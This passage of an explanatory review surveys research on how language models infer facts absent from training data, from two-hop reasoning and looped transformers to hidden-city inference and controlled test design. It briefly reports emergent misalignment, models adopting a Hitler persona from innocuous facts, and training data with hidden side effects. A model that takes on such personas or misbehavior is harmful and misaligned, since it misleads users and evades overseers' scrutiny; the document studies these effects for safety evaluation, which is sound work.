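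The failures are harder to explain. The small models studied by Wang and by Ye could use a fact as a second step only if a two-hop example in training had used it that way. No training example did this for the facts in Balesni, Korbak and Evans's test, so the failure there fits the small-model results. But if those results held generally, OLMo could not have used its new facts about mayors, and it often did. Fine-tuning evidently can put a new fact into the later layers in a usable form.

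The results may differ because of the bridge entity. OLMo's was a real city, which the model already had a well-established way to represent, while Llama's was an invented spouse, so fine-tuning had to create a representation that the early layers could produce and the later layers could use. This explanation would fit both results, but it is only a conjecture because Feng and colleagues did not test pairs of new facts.

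### Using the same layers twice

If chaining fails because each layer has its own weights, one remedy is to use the same layers for both lookups. A looped transformer does this by passing the text through one stack of layers several times within a single forward pass. When Wang and colleagues gave the upper four layers of their model the same weights as the lower four, the model began to answer questions built from the held-out 5% of facts, though only after much longer training.

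That experiment used 12.6 two-hop examples per fact. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that looping alone was not enough with two or four examples per fact. The training data stated all the facts of two separate graphs, each with 500 entities, but included two-hop sentences only from the first, so all questions about the second were unseen-bridge questions. An ordinary eight-layer model, a plain looped model and an existing looped design called DiscoLoop never answered more than 1.2% of these questions correctly.

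Zhang and Chen therefore designed a family of looped models called Baton. After the first loop, a Baton model computes a probability P(v) for every token v, and then the weighted average

Σ P(v) × E(v)

where E(v) is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. If the first loop has settled on Orlo, this average is almost exactly the embedding of "Orlo". The second loop can then read it as if the word had been in the prompt. The effect is similar to writing down the bridge entity, except that no text appears.

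From the successes and failures of different designs, they derived three conditions that support answering unseen-bridge questions:

- Both lookups use the computation that answers questions about single facts.
- The bridge entity enters the second lookup as a token embedding.
- The part of the model that gives the answer cannot copy an answer from the first loop.

The last condition matters because copying lets the model fit its training data without practising the lookup that new questions need.

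Zhang and Chen trained each design in two ways. Answer-only training corrects the model only on the last word of the fact, such as "Lund". Ordinary next-token training corrects it on every word. The table gives average accuracy on unseen-bridge questions, at its peak and at the end of training:

| Design | Answer-only, peak | Answer-only, end | Every token, peak | Every token, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
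| Baton-H | 100% | 96–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

Baton-H takes the bridge entity from the model's ordinary next-word prediction. After "Ann's employer's", next-token training teaches the model to predict a word such as "city", so it can't also predict "Orlo" there. This violates the first condition. Baton-Q and Baton-Q₀ avoid the conflict by finding the bridge in a separate stream whose predictions training does not correct, but Baton-Q accidentally allows copying.

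The researchers checked the conditions by changing one at a time:

- When they stopped correcting Baton-H on the one conflicting word, its peak rose from 0% to 93%, though it later fell to 6%.
- When they blocked copying in Baton-Q, its final accuracy with answer-only training rose from 29% to 80%.
- When they passed the bridge in Baton-Q₀ as a hidden state instead of an embedding, final accuracy with answer-only training fell from 99% to 2%, although the first loop still found the right bridge at least 99.9% of the time.

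The DiscoLoop paper reports about 98% on unseen-bridge questions, but Zhang and Chen could not reproduce this in 32 runs, and the disagreement is unresolved. They found that the second loop was copying the first loop's answer. When they prevented this, two runs reached 97% and 100%.

### Why the ability fades

Baton-Q₀ meets all three conditions but loses much of its ability to chain facts under next-token training. At the end of training, it still correctly answered every question about single facts in the second graph, and in most runs the first loop still found the bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions. Supplying the correct bridge entity raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so the failure is mainly in the second lookup.

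Zhang and Chen suspected the words that no model can predict with certainty. After "Ann's employer's", the next word could be any of ten relations, but the training set contains only some of the possible continuations. They split the error signal for each word into three parts:

q − e = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e)

Here q is the model's prediction and e is the word that follows. The symbol p_train denotes the frequencies in the training set, and p_ref is what a predictor would give if it treated all entities alike. The middle part draws the model toward accidental features of the training set, and the last part is random variation between examples.

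Removing the random variation raised final accuracy from 49% to 73%. Removing the middle part as well gave 58%, so these two parts cannot fully explain the decline. When the researchers also trained the model to predict only the answer in each two-hop sentence, accuracy stayed at 99–100%. Training on the other words damages the second lookup, but the researchers do not know how.

The three conditions and the decline have been shown only for models with about 3.4 million weights and a single sentence pattern. With another common way of encoding word order, even answer-only training showed some decline, ending at 82% for Baton-Q₀. It is not known whether next-token training hinders chaining in large language models in the same way.

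Developers have already built looped language models with billions of weights. An overseer who evaluates one should not assume that the model can't use a fact just because the fact was never a second step in training.

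## Filling gaps from the structure of a whole set of facts

A two-hop question depends on one chain of facts, but other inferences depend on the structure of a whole set of facts. If training documents compare seven runners only in neighbouring pairs (the first with the second, the second with the third and so on), those six comparisons determine the whole order. A model that has worked out the order can compare any two runners without going through the ones in between.

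### Learning an order from neighbouring pairs

In *Out-of-Context Relational Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested such inferences on three open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They added invented words to each model's vocabulary and trained only the embeddings of those words, so the models could learn where the new words belong but not a new way of reasoning. Training used yes-or-no questions such as "Is a smaller than b?" in several phrasings, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

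In the ordering experiment, ten words formed a chain from smallest to largest. At first, the training data contained only the nine true comparisons between neighbours. Llama 3 8B then accepted 97–99% of the true comparisons between words further apart. But it had learned to call nearly every comparison true, and it rejected only 1% of the false ones that swapped two neighbours.

The researchers then added false comparisons to the training data: a word with itself, and neighbours in the wrong order. The test now mixed true and false comparisons, so guessing would score 50%. They treated equality and inclusion (one set lying strictly inside another) in the same way, with shorter chains. The table shows Llama's accuracy by the number of steps between the two words:

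| Relation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than | 61% | 55% | 61% | 65% | 65% | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| Equal to | 57% | 55% | 45% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Strictly inside | 66% | 63% | 68% | – | – | – | – | – |

Llama did better on words further apart in the ordering. If it had chained the comparisons one at a time, it should have done worse on them. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and animals and call it the symbolic distance effect. The model probably gives each word a position on a scale, and small errors in position rarely matter when two words are far apart. When the researchers averaged the embeddings from all ten runs and plotted them, the words lay along a curve in the right order, much as Llama's embeddings of ordinary numbers do. Single runs did not show this curve. Equality does not place words on a scale, and Llama's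 accuracy on it stayed close to chance.

In the published version of the paper, Shaki and colleagues conclude that the core of the reasoning happens during training, not when the model answers. This is the second of Evans's two mechanisms, in which training has already combined the premises. The experiment's design made this outcome more likely, because training could change only the embeddings, but the result still shows that comparisons between neighbours can be enough to place every item. The models were also inconsistent between questions, although the right answer usually emerged over several phrasings. A target fact, like a premise, therefore needs more than one test question.

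They also attribute the reversal curse to the ambiguity of the word "is", but this claim is more doubtful. Llama recognised 62–72% of reversed equalities, but the questions name both items, so the model only has to recognise the reversed fact, which is easier than recalling it. Mistral, a model of similar size, scored no better than chance.

### The same order in the prompt

Llama did worse than chance, at 37–39%, when the comparisons were in the prompt. That contrast is not quite fair, because the prompt contained only true comparisons between neighbours. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more closely matched experiment with a small two-layer transformer. The model saw two images of handwritten characters and had to pick which ranked higher in an order of seven, A to G. All its training questions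 were about neighbours.

In one version, the order stayed the same throughout training, so the model could store it in its weights. It went on to rank pairs it had never seen together, and did so better the further apart they were. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives every item a rank and computes

score(x, y) = rank(x) − rank(y)

The model is trained to give a score of 1 whenever x is the item just above y. The ranks 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3 satisfy all six comparisons. They also give B a score of 2 over D and 4 over F, although no training example compared those items. Inside the model, the main direction of variation arranged pairs by how far apart the two items were in the ranking.

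In the other version, each training example had new images in a new order, and the prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs with their labels. The model learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label. This worked for neighbours but failed for other pairs, except those that included A or G. Those exceptions make up 9 of the 15 pairs that are not neighbours, and they require no transitive inference because A never loses a comparison and G never wins one. A test of transitive inference should leave such pairs out or score them separately.

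The small model could succeed in training by copying alone, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding that models reason much better from the prompt than from memory. When Geerts and colleagues also trained it on pairs that were not neighbours, it learned to infer the order from the prompt. It could also do this without any training on rankings if it had first been trained to fit a linear rule to examples in the prompt. Large models encounter many such tasks in ordinary text.

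Geerts and colleagues tested seven large models, and the results fit this view. They described an order in the prompt, told the models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, and asked for an immediate yes or no. All but the smallest model did better with the number line. The difference was largest when stored knowledge could not help because the order contradicted real sizes, for example by ranking a goldfish above a whale.

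A set of neighbouring pairs doesn't show whether the relation is transitive. If Ann beat Ben at chess and Ben beat Cleo, Cleo may still beat Ann. A model that ranks the players on a single scale will conclude that Ann would beat Cleo, so a test should include relations like this one among its invalid inferences.

### A lookup table or a map

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) argue that models store networks of facts as something like a map. They call this geometric memory and contrast it with the usual picture, associative memory, in which the weights work as a lookup table of pairs.

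For a graph with a single kind of link, let Φ(u) be the embedding of entity u. In associative memory, the strength of the model's association between u and v is

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(a) Φ(b)ᵀ

and the sum runs over every stated link (a, b). The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular to one another, so they contain no information about the graph. All the facts are in the table W. In geometric memory, the simplest formula has no table:

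score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The facts are in the positions of the embeddings, and entities that are close in the graph have similar embeddings.

For example, a railway line might have five stations, A–B–C–D–E, with training data that states only which stations are next to each other. The lookup table gives each station its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The map represents each station as an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface, turned 30° from the one before, so the score for two stations is the cosine of the angle between their arrows.

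| Pair | Links apart | Lookup table | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |
| A and E | 4 | 0 | −0.50 |

The lookup table and the map both fit the training data, because both score a station's neighbours above all other stations. (On the map, a station scores highest with itself, which real networks learn to suppress.) But the lookup table treats C and E alike, while the map places C nearer to A than E is, a fact that no training example stated.

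The 30° angles are only for illustration. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that, in the simplest networks they studied, the positions follow the leading eigenvectors of the graph, which are the patterns that dominate counts of increasingly long routes through it. Training on single links can therefore produce information about distant entities. These networks placed entities in a space without being designed to, unlike link prediction methods such as TransE.

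### Finding the top of a long chain

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether a model can reason with such a map by using a path-star graph, in which many separate chains of equal length start from one central point. The chains are like chains of command that all start with the same director. Given the person at the bottom of a chain, the model must name the person directly below the director.

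The training data included every link in the graph. In the hardest version, it also included the answer for 75% of the chains, but none of the steps in between. The test used the remaining chains, which the model had seen only as single links. If the model stored the links as a lookup table, it would have to go up the chain one link at a time, and the time needed to learn this from final answers alone should grow exponentially with the chain's length. If it stored them as a map, it would only have to pick the person below the director who is closest to the person at the bottom.

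A transformer trained from scratch succeeded with chains of six to ten links. On unseen chains, its accuracy reached 100% on some graphs and was far above chance on others, in graphs of up to 50,000 entities. Two other results suggest that it used a map:

- When the researchers froze the embeddings, so that the model could store the links only as a lookup table, it failed to learn the task.
- The embeddings of the top and bottom of a chain were closer to each other than to those of other chains. This was also true of models trained only on single links, with no questions about whole chains.

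The models trained only on links did well on unseen chains after fine-tuning on the question. So a model can contain the information needed for an inference before it can answer questions about it, and a small amount of later training may be enough for it to answer them.

On large graphs, models succeeded only when the training data stated every link in both directions, as in "Eva manages Ann" and "Ann reports to Eva". Otherwise they failed because of the reversal curse, since they had to work upwards from the bottom of the graph. On smaller graphs, models formed a map even without the reversed links. When the graph was in the prompt rather than in the training data, models trained on next-token prediction failed even on tiny graphs.

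The title of the paper admits that nobody knows why models prefer the map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested the obvious explanations:

- Questions about long routes may force the model to build a map. But maps also formed without such questions.
- The model may lack room for a lookup table. But the same designs could store one when their embeddings were frozen.
- A lookup table may be harder to learn. But on tiny graphs it took two training steps, while a map took about 100.
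- A map may be more compact. But for graphs with few links per entity, a lookup table takes at most twice as much space.

Huang and colleagues' explanation for how models extend associations does not obviously apply either, because it concerns how a model fills entries that the training data leaves open. Here the training data already determines every link.

These results come from symbolic tasks, with small to medium-sized models and mostly one shape of graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results extend to other graphs or to natural language, where names and relations take many forms. Large language models still do worse with each extra hop, which would be surprising if they had a good map of all the facts they have learned.

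If large models do store some facts this way, an inference will sometimes be easier than the number of steps in its derivation suggests. Densely connected subjects would then deserve more attention than isolated facts. A map is also less exact than a table. It can place two people close together without showing how they are related, so a model may report a link that does not exist.

### Link prediction by language models

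Real knowledge graphs have many relations, and the rules that connect them are not given. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on such graphs and tested them much as link prediction methods are tested. The models used the Llama design, had between 0.3 million and 1.3 billion weights, and were trained from scratch only on triples of subject, relation and object. In the main experiments, a random number replaced each entity and relation, as in (1254, 22, 765), so the models could not use names as clues. The test used 1,000 triples left out of training. For each, the model was given the subject and relation and had to choose the object from ten options.

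One graph was FB15K-237, a standard link prediction benchmark with 310,116 real-world triples, 14,505 entities and 237 relations. Since nobody wrote down the rules behind it, some of the missing triples may not be derivable at all. The researchers therefore also generated graphs from known rules:

1. Draw random rules, each of which derives one relation from a chain of two to four others.
2. Start with a small graph that contains an example of every rule.
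3. Add entities one at a time, linking them more often to entities that already have many links, as in real graphs.
4. At regular intervals, add all the triples that follow from the rules.
5. Cut the graph to the intended size and proportion of derivable triples, making sure that every test triple still follows from the training triples.

A typical graph had 100,000 triples, 10,000 entities, 100 relations and 50 rules.

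The nine wrong options in the test were random entities, so a model that had learned only what kind of entity follows a relation could rule out many of them. Accuracy above 10% is therefore not enough to show that a model applied a rule.

Larger models always fitted the training triples better, but after long training they did not always do better on the missing ones. As model size increased, the test loss (a measure of how little probability the model gives the right answer) fell and then rose. The smallest models could not capture the patterns, while the largest overfitted, meaning that they fitted details of the training triples and did worse on new ones. A large model could still match the best result if training stopped early enough. Wang and colleagues therefore define the optimal size as the smallest at which a model can come close to the lowest test loss reached at any size.

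The optimal size grew with the number of triples, relations and entities, but hardly changed with the number of rules. Accuracy improved when a larger share of the training triples were derivable, though only up to a point. To learn a rule, a model has to see both its premises and its conclusions often enough, so it may infer little from a set of premises if the training data rarely contains similar conclusions.

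### What 0.008 bits per weight means

To predict the optimal size, Wang and colleagues devised a measure called graph search entropy. Imagine following links at random through the graph. At every step there is some uncertainty about which entity comes next and which relation leads to it. The measure adds these two amounts and multiplies the sum by the number of entities, N:

H(G) = N × (log₂ λ + Hʳ)

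Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which works as an average number of onward links. The uncertainty about the relation is

Hʳ = −Σᵢ ρᵢ Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ log₂ Sᵢⱼ

where ρᵢ is the share of time the random walk spends at entity i, and Sᵢⱼ is the probability that it leaves i by relation j.

For example, suppose each of 10,000 entities has eight onward links, four for each of two relations. Then λ is 8, which gives 3 bits, and the relation adds 1 bit. The total is 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 bits.

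Across the generated graphs, the optimal model size rose by about 124 weights for each additional bit, or 0.008 bits per weight. By this estimate, if one graph has 40,000 more bits than another, its optimal model has about 5 million more weights. The fit was fairly close (R² = 0.85, where 1 is perfect), and the relationship also predicted the optimal size for FB15K-237 well.

Earlier estimates put storage at about 2 bits per weight, 250 times as much. Part of the gap arises because the storage estimates count the information in the facts themselves, whereas graph search entropy measures how hard the graph is to search. The gap therefore doesn't mean that inferring a fact takes 250 times as much capacity as memorising one.

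The figure of 0.008 bits per weight describes the smallest model that gets the best result available on a given graph, and that result may be far from perfect. Multiplying the figure by the 8 billion weights of a model such as Llama 3 8B gives 64 million bits, which is not a limit on what the model can infer. The figure also comes from graphs with random numbers for names. Real names and descriptions carry information that models can share between entities, and Wang and colleagues expect that models trained on natural language would need no more weights than their theory predicts, and possibly fewer.

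The U-shaped curve does not show that large models are worse at inference either. In the main experiments on generated graphs, the models saw each of 100,000 triples about 100 times, and the largest models fell behind only after that much repetition. Developers rarely repeat most of their pretraining text that often. Wang and colleagues say their results do not apply directly to models trained on large text collections. An overseer can't tell from the number of weights whether a model can make a given inference, and has to test it on the particular facts in question.

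## Inferring a hidden fact from many partial clues

Comparisons between neighbouring runners determine the whole order. In other cases the training documents do not strictly imply the target fact, but fit it far better than they fit any alternative. Philosophers call the inference induction when it draws a general conclusion from many observations, and abduction when it picks the best explanation for them. Language models can do some of both from memory, though not reliably.

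### An unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether a model could work out a dangerous fact that a developer had removed from its training data, if hints to it remained. They used the identity of a city as a harmless substitute for such a fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance or direction between a known city and one identified only by a code name, such as "City 50337", then asked the model which city the code name referred to.

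Suppose it is Paris. The table gives distances in kilometres, treating the Earth as a sphere:

| Possible location | From New York | From Tokyo | From Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 5,880 | 15,490 | 12,570 |
| Amsterdam | 5,860 | 9,290 | 6,670 |
| A point in the Pacific, far off Mexico | 5,840 | 9,710 | 17,630 |
| Paris | 5,840 | 9,710 | 6,480 |

If the model has only one clue, that the place is 5,840 km from New York, the place could be anywhere on a circle that runs through Paris and passes close to Amsterdam and Lima. The distance from Tokyo gives a second circle, which crosses the first at only two points, Paris and a spot in the Pacific. The distance from Nairobi rules out the spot in the Pacific.

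The real task was harder because the researchers added random errors to the distances, which turns each circle into a broad ring. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, so that no nearby city could reveal the answer. But the model had far more than three clues, with 5,045 training examples for each of the five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos).

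Across ten fine-tuned models, the immediate answer named the right city 56% of the time. A model that had learned only which five cities were involved would average 20%. The models also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, so they could use the hidden city to infer other facts.

The models were less good at estimating distances. Their estimates for far-off cities were wrong by 283 km on average, and they did worse on cities within 2,000 km, probably because they had trouble giving distances shorter than any they had seen in training.

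### Coins, functions and unknown values

Four other tasks hid different kinds of fact:

| Each training example gives | The model has to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the probabilities usually leaned the right way |
| One input and output of a function with a random name | What the function does | Right for most simple functions, poor for more complicated ones |
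| Three inputs and outputs of one of two functions, with no names | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether the sum of several unknown values, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | Each value | 80% probability on the right value |

The coins show how weak a single clue can be. To decide between a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 70% of the time, start with even odds and multiply by a factor for every flip:

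odds = (0.8 / 0.7)^heads × (0.2 / 0.3)^tails

Ten flips with eight heads favour a coin that lands heads 80% of the time over one that lands heads 70% of the time by odds of only 1.3 to 1, while 100 flips with 80 heads raise the odds to 13 to 1. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. They could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

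In the functions task, the model might learn that an input of 19 gives 6, which fits both "subtract 13" and "divide by 3 and round down". If it also learns that 30 gives 10, only the second rule fits both pairs. The models were trained only on such pairs for 19 functions and, for 8 of them, also on sums and combinations of functions. They could then often write the rule as a line of code, even for rules such as "add 883", which are unlikely to appear often in pretraining text.

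The models could also work backwards from an output to its input, although they were trained only on the forward direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this is consistent with the reversal curse, because a model that has identified the function can use what it already knows about inverting functions, without having to recall a stored pair in reverse.

To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also asked for each function's definition under the other functions' names. A model that always answers with one of the 19 definitions, without knowing which name goes with which definition, averages 1 in 19 on this baseline. The models beat the baselines on every task, but their answers varied considerably between training runs and with the wording of the question. They found it especially hard to combine two hidden functions, beating the baseline by only 6% when asked to apply one function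 to the result of another, and by 20% when asked to add or subtract two functions.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave both models. On three of the four, it was no better at predicting new examples like those in its training data, so its advantage came from better inference rather than from learning the data more closely.

Models answer two-hop questions much better when the facts are in the prompt. Here, though, GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the unknown values when it had to work from the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models infer the hidden fact during training, because a model that can't combine the clues when they are in its prompt is unlikely to recall them all from memory and combine them in one forward pass. That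 seems right for GPT-3.5, but it may not hold for current models, since even GPT-4 handled the prompts better in early trials.

### Later attempts to repeat the result

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. With adapters in every layer, the model learned the training task but almost never identified the hidden city or function, probably because it fitted the training examples too closely. With an adapter in a single well-chosen layer, it was highly accurate at identifying the function they studied most closely and had some success with the cities.

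The outcome also depends on when in pretraining the model is tested. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned saved copies of the open model OLMo 3 from different points in its pretraining, again on hidden cities and functions. The ability to name them appeared, vanished and came back from one copy to the next, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

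In a related test, the prompt contained 90 to 102 everyday facts about a famous person but not the person's name. From about 2 trillion training tokens onward, the version with 32 billion weights identified Adolf Hitler in about 90% of cases. Its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of the person's doctor, jumped between 20% and 95% from one saved copy of the model to the next.

Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of answering compete for limited room in the network, and that recent training data influences which one the model uses. Larger models generalised more often, but on harder tasks they were just as erratic as smaller ones. A developer testing for a dangerous inference should therefore test the model it plans to release, not an earlier copy.

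### Recognising a chatbot by its behaviour

A model may also infer a hidden fact that it has read about, if it can recognise the signs. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them.

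The researchers then showed the models conversations in which the assistant behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked for the assistant's name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, though it already gave that name 49% of the time with no replies to go on. It had trouble naming the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's vowels made it less likely to say "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini never succeeded.

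The replies were in the prompt, so the model had to recall only the chatbot descriptions from training. A second experiment put the replies in the training data too. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o over seven rounds on answers with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A model that had first been trained on the chatbot descriptions reached a 50% share after four rounds, while a model without that training needed all seven.

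If the first model learned faster because it had recognised Axolotl, it should also have given that name when asked. It did so more often at first, but the rate fell from the third round on, and by the sixth it was lower than before training. The model may have recognised the chatbot and then forgotten the name during training, but the experiment can't show that.

### Eras and identities that no example mentions

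In these studies, the researchers asked the model for the hidden fact. A model may also act on a hidden fact without being asked about it. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described "weird generalization", in which narrow and individually harmless training data changes a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes one of their results, in which a model trained to answer with nineteenth-century bird names came to act in general as if it were living in that century.

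Models can also infer an identity from partial clues. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts about Hitler's life, such as his taste in music, without naming him. When asked who it was, the model answered as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% of the time after five.

Putting facts in the prompt had a similar effect without any training. Llama 3.3 70B took on the identity half the time after about 6 facts and nearly always after 15. Its answers to unrelated questions, such as those about gender roles, also became worse. Their average score for good behavior, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from about 92 to 53 on five questions chosen to reveal such changes, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

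Berczi and colleagues explain the sudden change as a choice of the best explanation, in which each fact adds to the log-odds of an identity. Some invented numbers show how this works. If the odds against an identity start at a million to one, and each fact is ten times as likely under that identity as otherwise, then

log₁₀(odds) = −6 + number of facts

After three facts the odds are still a thousand to one against, after six they are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one in favour. No single fact reveals the identity, so a person who checks the examples one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them.

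The explanation also predicts failure when the clues aren't tied together by an identity the model already knows well. Lists of bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes had essentially no effect in the prompt, even with 90 examples, although all three had worked in Betley's fine-tuning experiments.

Terry also found a failure with fine-tuning. He trained one copy of a Qwen model to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, expecting the first to move right politically and the second to move left. Both copies changed their political answers, but in much the same way and without a clear lean. They may just have learned to voice opinions, or become less coherent. Like the models that Huang and colleagues taught baseless associations, these copies show that a model can learn something different from its data than a sensible reader would.

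Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to collect 6,575 training sets that look ordinary but cause unexpected behaviour. Many of them also affected models of other sizes and from other developers. Machine learning researchers who read samples from 64 sets predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model. Because the search selected for surprising cases, ordinary training data should be easier to judge.

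Some of these side effects are not inferences. Some of the sets came from methods based on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers.

### Reasoning or compression?

Researchers disagree about whether "reasoning" is the right word for any of this. The sceptical view is that training compresses data, and that a hidden fact is often the shortest summary of it. Distances on Earth go up to about 20,000 km, so to the nearest 100 km there are 200 possible values, or about 7.6 bits per distance. Storing 5,045 distances one by one would take up to

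5,045 × 7.6 ≈ 38,000 bits

Picking out one city from 50,000 takes about 16 bits of information, and the model's existing knowledge of geography then supplies the distances, apart from the random errors. Before fine-tuning, the model already has a concept of Paris, connected to France, French food and the right place on the map. Fine-tuning only has to attach "City 50337" to that concept, and every step in that direction improves the predictions. The model can then answer questions about the city's food without being trained on them.

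Wang and Engels's team compared what the adapter added to Gemma's internal state at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always lay along the same line. In place of the adapter, the researchers then trained a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added wherever the code name appeared. With this vector, the model identified hidden cities and functions at least as well as it had with the adapter. The same method worked for a model that had to describe the taste for risk it had been trained to have.

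Work on emergent misalignment supports the same conclusion. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to misbehave in one subject only, but that training it to do so required an extra penalty on changes to its output. The general version fitted the training data better and was more robust.

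Other results suggest that the spread follows regular patterns. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the bad behaviour was stronger on prompts that the original model represented as more similar to the training prompts, with an average correlation of about 0.7 across 12 settings. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), how much a trained persona spreads from one subject to another follows almost the same curve across model sizes and families.

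People who consider this real inference can accept these findings. Treutlein and colleagues define the ability by its result, which is that the model combines many documents to infer a fact that none of them states, then uses it for tasks that training never included. A steering vector shows where the conclusion ended up, but the model may still have inferred it, since drawing a conclusion from evidence also compresses that evidence. Wang and colleagues also found that the trained vectors looked quite unlike the difference between "Tokyo" and the code name, and unlike one another when they repeated the training. Attaching a label to a concept also explains the results for the two unnamed functions less easily, since there was no label, although the models did poorly on that task.

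Both sides expect a model to find Paris. They differ on how far the ability should reach, and several experiments could test that:

- Hide something for which the model has no ready concept, such as an invented town with its own invented customs. If training can only point to existing concepts, the model should fail. The failures with bird names and dishes in the prompt fit that prediction, and the success with "add 883" counts a little against it.
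- Make one hidden fact a clue to another. A model that can build on its own conclusions could get much further than any single document would suggest. The small gain on combined functions is the best evidence so far, and it is weak.
- Ask questions that a mere association can't answer. Imran and colleagues propose "Which chatbot would not have given these replies?" and "Are you named after an amphibian?"
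- Check whether mistakes agree. If a model wrongly describes "add 14" as "add 13", it should also answer 32 when given 19. If it answers 33, its description and its predictions do not come from the same stored conclusion.

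## Building and scoring a controlled test

A tester can check whether a model can make a certain kind of inference by teaching it the premises, keeping the conclusions out of its training data, and then asking for them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* warns of two ways to misread the result. A spurious success is a right answer that involved no reasoning, and a spurious failure is a wrong answer caused by the artificial setup.

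The example in this section tests whether a model can infer the town where someone works from the name of their employer and the employer's location. The test has 200 held-out questions and 50 possible towns. The model answers 12 questions correctly, or 6%, which is low but three times the 2% expected from guessing.

### Step 1: choose the facts

The choice between synthetic and natural facts determines what the test can prove.

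| Premises | What a success shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic | The model combined the facts, unless the test data leaked the answer | Little about facts learned in pretraining |
| One synthetic, one natural | The model combined a new fact with an old one | Little, unless the model can recall the natural fact |
| Both natural | Little, unless the tester can search the training data for the answer | The model probably can't combine these facts, if it can recall both |

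A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records should use the mixed design, because that design matches its situation. Someone worried that a model could derive a hazardous conclusion from published science needs to test with natural facts, and has to accept more doubt about whether the model used shortcuts.

The example uses two synthetic premises. The people and companies are invented, but the towns can be real, because no earlier document places an invented company in any of them.

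### Step 2: generate entities, relations and rules

In an invented world, the tester knows every fact and can make the rules hold without exception. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a world of 2,048 entities arranged in three random circular orders. Each of its 24 relations links an entity to the one a fixed distance away in one of the circles, from one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise. Within a circle, two single steps clockwise always equal one double step, which can be used to test composition, and a step anticlockwise always undoes a step clockwise, which can be used to test inversion. Random graphs like those of Wang, Tan and colleagues are more suitable for a world with many kinds of relation.

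The example needs only one rule: people work in the town where their employer is based. No company has branch offices. There are 600 companies, 12 in each of the 50 towns. A random draw assigns each company to a town, so nothing about a company predicts its town. Company names must not contain clues to the town either, so no company based in Lund can be called Lundberg.

The fewer possible answers a question has, the higher the score from guessing. *Physics of Language Models* used three people in its two-hop questions because guessing between two would score 50%. With 50 towns as possible answers, each correct equally often, guessing scores 2%, so a fairly small number of correct answers can be convincing evidence that the model isn't guessing.

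### Step 3: hold out the conclusions

The training data must contain every premise but none of the conclusions under test. It should also contain some other conclusions, so that the model can learn the rule from examples. The example has 800 employees in three groups:

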